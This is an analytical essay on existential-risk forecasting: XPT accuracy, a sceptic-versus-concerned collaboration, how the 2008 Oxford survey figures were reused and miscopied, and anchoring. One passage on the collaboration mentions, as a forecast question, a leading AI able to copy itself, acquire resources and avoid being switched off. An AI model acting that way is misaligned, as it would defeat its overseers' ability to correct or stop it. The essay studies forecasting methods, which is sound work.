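Confidence in human defences affected the estimates for disease too. XPT teams noted that historical rates implied a 20% to 24% chance of a natural disease killing more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The superforecasters' median was only 3.6%, and the biorisk experts' was 8.1%. Forecasters who went below the historical rate most often cited better medicine and technology.

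### How accurate the forecasters have been

Nobody can check the forecasts for 2100 yet, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the results for 38 short-run questions, out of the XPT's 172 questions, that had resolved by mid-2025.

Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. Three questions were about scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and a fourth was about winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

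| AI result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, questions from many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The AI experts were less surprised by each of the four results. This is some reason to listen to them about the speed of AI progress, but the results are closely related, so they are much weaker evidence than four separate tests would be.

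Superforecasters and experts made the opposite mistake about green technology by expecting too much progress, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year. The median forecasts were 320,000 tonnes for superforecasters and 600,000 for experts.

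The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both did much better than members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple methods, one that assumed no change and another that continued the existing trend. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual ones. This supports Sandberg and Bostrom's choice to report a group's median, but it does not show that a median is accurate for an unprecedented event eight decades away.

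The institute also compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so the results so far give no reason to prefer either 3% or 0.38%. But a single accuracy score combines very different subjects, so someone could score well on energy and weapons while understanding little about AI.

More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

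### Concerned and sceptical forecasters

Critics of the XPT wondered whether its participants had disagreed about AI only because they covered too many subjects too quickly. The institute tested this in a follow-up with 22 people that covered only AI. Eleven were sceptics from the XPT, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were worried about AI. People in effective altruism and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, had recommended them.

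The sceptics and the concerned participants worked together for about eight weeks, exchanging written arguments and talking on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 30. At the start, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.1%, while the concerned group's was 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%.

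Karger thought that the participants had largely understood each other's arguments, so a lack of effort was not the main problem. The participants also did not expect near-term events to settle the disagreement. The organisers gave them dozens of questions that would have answers by 2030 and asked how each answer would change their estimates. On average, participants expected the answer to the most useful question to narrow the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point.

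The sceptics gave about a 1% chance that, by 2030, an independent evaluator would find that a leading AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. They said that such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. It would also have increased the other side's concern. However, people may be poor judges of how they would react to news, and several such findings together might have a larger effect than any one alone.

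The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically important fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. Disagreement about whether such AI would exist by then therefore cannot explain the gap between these two groups.

The concerned and sceptical groups disagreed more about how soon disaster might follow. The institute also asked about the next 1,000 years, using a broader definition of disaster that included both extinction and cases in which AI halved the population and made life much worse for people. The concerned group put the probability at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%. Many sceptics thus regarded AI as a serious danger, though probably not one for this century. They reasoned partly that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group compared advanced AI to the arrival of humans, who wiped out several other species fairly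 quickly.

A group's median estimate can depend heavily on how many sceptics and how many concerned people it contains. If seven of 13 respondents put the risk at 0.12% and six put it at 20%, the median is 0.12%. Replacing one sceptic with a concerned person raises it to 20%, although nobody has changed their mind. Opinions at Oxford may not have been so sharply divided, but the median of 5% there could also have depended on who attended.

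### Other rankings after 2008

The philosopher Toby Ord, who had spoken at the Oxford conference, published his own estimates in *The Precipice* in 2020, and Hadshar lists them beside the XPT results. For existential catastrophe by 2120, Ord gave AI 10%, engineered pandemics 3.3%, nuclear war 0.1% and natural pandemics 0.01%. His total for all causes was one in six. These four risks ranked in the same order at Oxford, but Ord's estimate for AI was 100 times his estimate for nuclear war, compared with five times at Oxford. Existential catastrophe is a wider category than extinction, which may have raised his estimate for AI relative to the others.

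Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, also put AI above disease. They gave a 1.9% chance of extinction by AI before 2100. Williams gives a Metaculus estimate of 0.17% for a biological disaster that kills more than 95% of humanity by the same date. The estimate for disease is much lower even though it includes disasters that some people survive.

The XPT also produced a ranking by priority. The institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the dangers and how they would assign 100 new researchers. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share. The institute also asked them to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on such risks. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave the largest share to nuclear war and the second largest to AI. Hadshar suggests they thought AI had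 received too little funding so far, even though they would spend more in total on preventing nuclear war.

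## How the 2008 figures were reused, and whether later forecasts are independent of them

Later writers mostly quoted two numbers from the 2008 Oxford survey, the 19% for extinction from any cause and the 5% for extinction from AI. Many left out Sandberg and Bostrom's warnings, and some introduced errors. XPT forecasters could also read the old figures, so their agreement with the Oxford respondents may not be independent evidence.

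### The 19% for extinction from any cause

In a 2013 paper on preventing existential risk, Bostrom wrote that estimates of 10–20% for the total risk this century were fairly typical among people who had examined the question. He cited the survey in support, keeping the caveats that it was an informal poll and that its respondents might not represent experts in general. But the survey's 19% was for extinction alone, while the 10–20% covered existential catastrophes of every kind. Anyone who accepts the 19% should put the total higher, perhaps above 20%.

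Bostrom also described the respondents as mainly academic experts. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom had called them only "participants", and anyone who paid the fee could attend.

One LessWrong commenter wrote that "we can at least defer to the judgment of experts", who had given humanity "a mean 79% probability of surviving this century". Sandberg and Bostrom published a median, not a mean, and their 19% chance of extinction leaves an 81% chance of survival. These minor errors matter less than the commenter's use of the figure to settle an argument without mentioning any of the doubts about it.

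Others in the discussion objected that the respondents were mostly experts on a single risk and that nobody is an expert on "the future". One suggested asking specialists about the danger they study and multiplying the chances of survival. Applying this method to specialists' estimates from the later XPT for AI, nuclear war, both kinds of pandemic and other natural dangers gives about a 4.5% chance of extinction, less than a quarter of the Oxford figure. The method assumes that the dangers are independent and leaves out any not on the list.

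Aird treated the 19% more carefully in his database, last updated in May 2020. He recorded that it was a median, kept the original wording and deadline, and noted that the report plotted the individual answers. His entry left out the warning about blanks, but he advised readers to check original sources.

The database also converts estimates of total risk to a rate per century. Eight estimates have a usable figure, ranging from 1.25% to 51%, with an average of 18.2% and a median of 17.6%. A "Subjective Quality Weighting" column gives the Oxford survey 10 points, Metaculus 3 and each of the other six 1. It is unclear who chose these weights. The printed average and median are unweighted. A weighted median would be 20.5%, the Oxford figure converted to a full century, because that survey has 10 of the 19 points. Giving a group somewhat more weight than a single author is reasonable, but it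 is hard to justify giving one informal survey more weight than all the other estimates combined.

### The 5% for AI

In 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute surveyed people working on the long-term effects of AI. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer among the 44 respondents was 30%, six times the Oxford figure.

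In the discussion below *Existential risk from AI survey results*, Aird listed ten earlier estimates that seemed notably lower, including the one from Oxford. He pointed out that the Oxford question covered only extinction and only superintelligent AI, but guessed that respondents in 2008 would have considered this more than half of the existential risk from AI. If so, their figure for the whole risk would have been below 10%. It would have reached 30% only if they thought extinction by superintelligence was a sixth of the whole risk. Aird told readers to take his comparisons "with oodles of salt", a stronger version of the original warning.

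Bensinger had suspected that people lower their public estimates to avoid seeming strange, in which case anonymous surveys should produce higher numbers. One commenter replied that three earlier anonymous surveys, including the Oxford one, had produced lower numbers than Bensinger's survey, and that each had "a decent number of participants". The Oxford survey may have had only 13. Another commenter thought the 2008 survey was too old to count as evidence.

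The choice of respondents explains part of the gap. Of the 27 people in Bensinger's survey who named an employer, five worked at his institute, and the median among those five was 70%. Only one of 43 worked there in Clarke and colleagues' 2020 survey, which had an overall median of 10% for existential catastrophe due to AI. But the median among Bensinger's respondents from other named organisations was 26%.

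The XPT's organisers also quoted the 5%. In the post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Hadshar lists "Sandberg and Bostrom, 2100, 5%" twice, once beside the XPT's forecasts for catastrophe and once beside those for extinction. Footnotes explain that the first figure refers to a billion deaths and the second to extinction, and warn that other forecasts may use different definitions and dates. But neither table mentions that the survey was informal or that Sandberg and Bostrom suspected bias, so readers could take its figures for the same kind of forecast as the others listed.

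Hadshar's tables also have rows for nuclear war and for engineered and natural diseases, but do not include the Oxford figures for them. That is understandable in a post about AI, though it means readers see the 5% without the ranking it came from, in which nanotechnology weapons had the same median.

### Errors in copying

Beard and colleagues complained that researchers still often cite estimates made with poor methods when better ones exist. If Aird is right about their appendix, it wrongly treats the survey's figures for individual dangers as having no deadline.

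Omitting the Oxford survey's deadline matters most when comparing it with a survey that had none. In a 2017 survey, machine-learning researchers gave a median probability of 5% to an extremely bad long-run outcome from advanced AI, such as extinction. The two groups appear to agree almost exactly if the deadline is ignored, but the Oxford respondents look more pessimistic when it is included, because their 5% was for extinction alone and covered fewer than a hundred years.

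Other figures in the same literature have changed by a factor of a hundred when copied. James Fodor, a critic of Toby Ord's book, put the existential risk from AI over the next century at 0.05%, according to Aird's database, but Hadshar's table lists 0.0005%. Someone probably added a percent sign to 0.0005, which is 0.05% written as a decimal. Aird's database has an error of the same size. It lists Pamlin and Armstrong's estimate for synthetic biology as 0.0001%, while their report gives 0.01%. Aird noted beside that entry that he had not properly read the source.

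An online bibliography listed the 2008 survey's abstract under an unrelated report, Cotton-Barratt et al.'s *Global catastrophic risks 2016* (2016). Anyone who relied on that entry would credit the survey to the wrong people.

### What the XPT's participants had seen

The XPT's organisers gave participants background material that included earlier estimates. A commenter on the results reported that the material on AI listed seven: 5%, 1 in 10, 5%, 5%, "0 to 10%", 0.05% and 5%. The commenter did not name the sources, but the numbers can be matched to published estimates.

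One participant recalled seeing Ord's 10% and an estimate by the researcher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith had multiplied the probabilities of a series of steps, such as people building advanced AI systems and those systems seeking power, and arrived at about 5% for existential catastrophe by 2070. The AI section of Aird's database begins with Ord's 10%, the Oxford survey's 5%, the 2017 survey's 5% and Pamlin and Armstrong's 0–10%. The same four figures appear in the same order as the second to fifth entries on the XPT's list. Further down, the database lists Fodor's 0.05% and about 5% from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher.

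| Figure on the list | Probable source | Connection with the other figures |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Carlsmith | None evident |
| 1 in 10 | Ord, 2020 | Ord spoke at the 2008 conference |
| 5% | Oxford survey, 2008 | |
| 5% | Survey of machine-learning researchers, 2017 | None evident |
| 0–10% | Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | They cited the Oxford survey for this range |
| 0.05% | Fodor, 2020 | Written as a reply to Ord |
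| 5% | Shah, 2020 | None evident |

The match is too close to be an accident, so the Oxford survey was very probably on the list. The survey may have counted twice, because Pamlin and Armstrong based their range partly on it. A participant who saw seven figures, most of them at or near 5%, could easily have overestimated how many people had reached that number independently.

Aird had warned in his database that the estimates were "unlikely to be very independent" because many of the people making them had probably seen one another's figures or talked at length. Shah reduced this problem by describing the 5% as an opinion "before updating on other people's views", which lets readers separate Shah's own judgement from what Shah learned from others.

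### Why agreement counts for less when people share information

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to shift toward a number they have already seen. In a 1974 paper, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described spinning a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asking people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

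The XPT's list was relevant to the question, so a participant could also have used it deliberately. Someone who knows little about AI has good reason to move towards the estimates of people who know more. Whether the influence comes from bias or from reasonable deference, the second estimate partly depends on the first.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) includes an example from Philip Tetlock, one of the XPT's organisers. President Obama asks ten advisers whether a raid on Osama bin Laden's hideout will succeed, and each puts the chance at 70%. If all ten have the same information and think alike, nine of the answers are redundant and the president should stay at 70%. If each knows something different, he should be more confident than any of them.

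Suppose each adviser started at 50% and found a separate piece of evidence that raised the chance to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Multiplying the odds for two such pieces gives 49 to 9, or about 84%. Ten pieces would give more than 99.9%.

When two groups independently estimate a 5% chance that AI will cause extinction, their combined evidence can support a much higher or lower figure, depending on where they started. If both started at 1% and each found separate evidence that raised its estimate to 5%, someone with both sets of evidence should conclude that the risk is about 22%. If both started at 50% and each found separate evidence that lowered its estimate to 5%, the combined figure would be below 0.3%. If the second group took its figure from the first, there is no new evidence to combine, and the estimate should stay at 5%.

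Two groups can also give the same estimate without either influencing the other or having good evidence. People like round numbers, and 5% is a natural choice for something unlikely but worth worrying about. The machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2017 probably knew little about the Oxford conference, so copying probably doesn't explain their 5%, though a shared habit of rounding plausibly could.

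Carlsmith's method may produce similar answers too. One XPT participant recalled that roughly an eighth of their group had copied the structure of Carlsmith's argument and inserted their own numbers. The participant also suspected that people who multiply a long chain of probabilities tend to choose something near 50% for any step they cannot picture clearly. For example, an argument with six steps at 60% each gives a final probability of 4.7%.

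### How strongly the earlier figures influenced the XPT

The AI experts' final median of 3% was close to most of the figures on the list, which is consistent with anchoring. The participant who recalled Ord's and Carlsmith's estimates had put extinction from AI at 22%. This participant thought that others had treated those two figures as the pessimistic extreme and had been reluctant to go higher. If so, the list lowered some estimates as well as raising others.

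Asking members of the public for odds instead of percentages, and giving them examples of rare events, cut their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, an employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, replied that this probably affected the XPT's participants less, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to thinking in probabilities. The critic who had raised the problem agreed, but argued that even a thousandfold shift among superforecasters, though far smaller than the shift among the public, would completely change the results.

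Some evidence suggests that considered views resist pressure. None of the ten self-described experts in Kestin and Soares's Harvard study raised their estimate after the talk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up on AI alone, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics' median moved only about 3% of the way towards the concerned group's, measured as a ratio. But these participants had settled opinions, and the organisers had recruited them for their disagreement. A nuclear specialist estimating the risk from AI for the first time might have moved much further.

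A considered view is also not necessarily independent. An expert who had thought about AI risk for years before 2022 had probably read Ord, and perhaps the Oxford survey, and might ignore the organisers' list because its contents were already familiar. The employee's reply is therefore a good answer to the worry that the list distorted the experts' opinions, but it does little to rule out that they had formed those opinions from the same sources.

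The superforecasters provide the strongest evidence against a large effect. They had the same material but clearly did not copy the earlier estimates. Their median fell from 0.5% to 0.38% during the tournament, moving further from 5%, the most common figure on the list.

They could still have started much lower and moved up. If a person's final answer *f* lies a fraction *w* of the way from their own view *v* to an anchor *a*, measured by ratios, then

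f = a^w × v^(1 − w).

With an anchor of 5% and a *w* of one half, a final answer of 0.38% would imply an original estimate of about 0.03%, which is below the superforecasters' median of 0.074% for extinction by nuclear war. AI would then have ranked first only because of the list, provided that nothing similar had raised the figure for nuclear war. A *w* of about 0.39 would make the original AI estimate equal to the nuclear one. In the follow-up, sceptics' estimates moved far less than that, so AI's first place among superforecasters probably does not depend on the list. But nobody measured the list's effect on people making their first estimate.

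The AI experts' 3% adds little evidence to the Oxford respondents' 5%, because many of the experts belonged to the community where such figures circulated and probably saw the Oxford figure again during the tournament. The superforecasters' ranking is more independent, because they rejected the size of the earlier estimates but still ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction by 2100.

Respondents who have never seen such figures are becoming harder to find. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) reported that millions of people had just discovered that leading AI researchers put the risk of human extinction at 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher. Organisers of future surveys could still measure the effect of their own material by showing earlier estimates to a random half of participants, and could ask everyone which figures they already knew.
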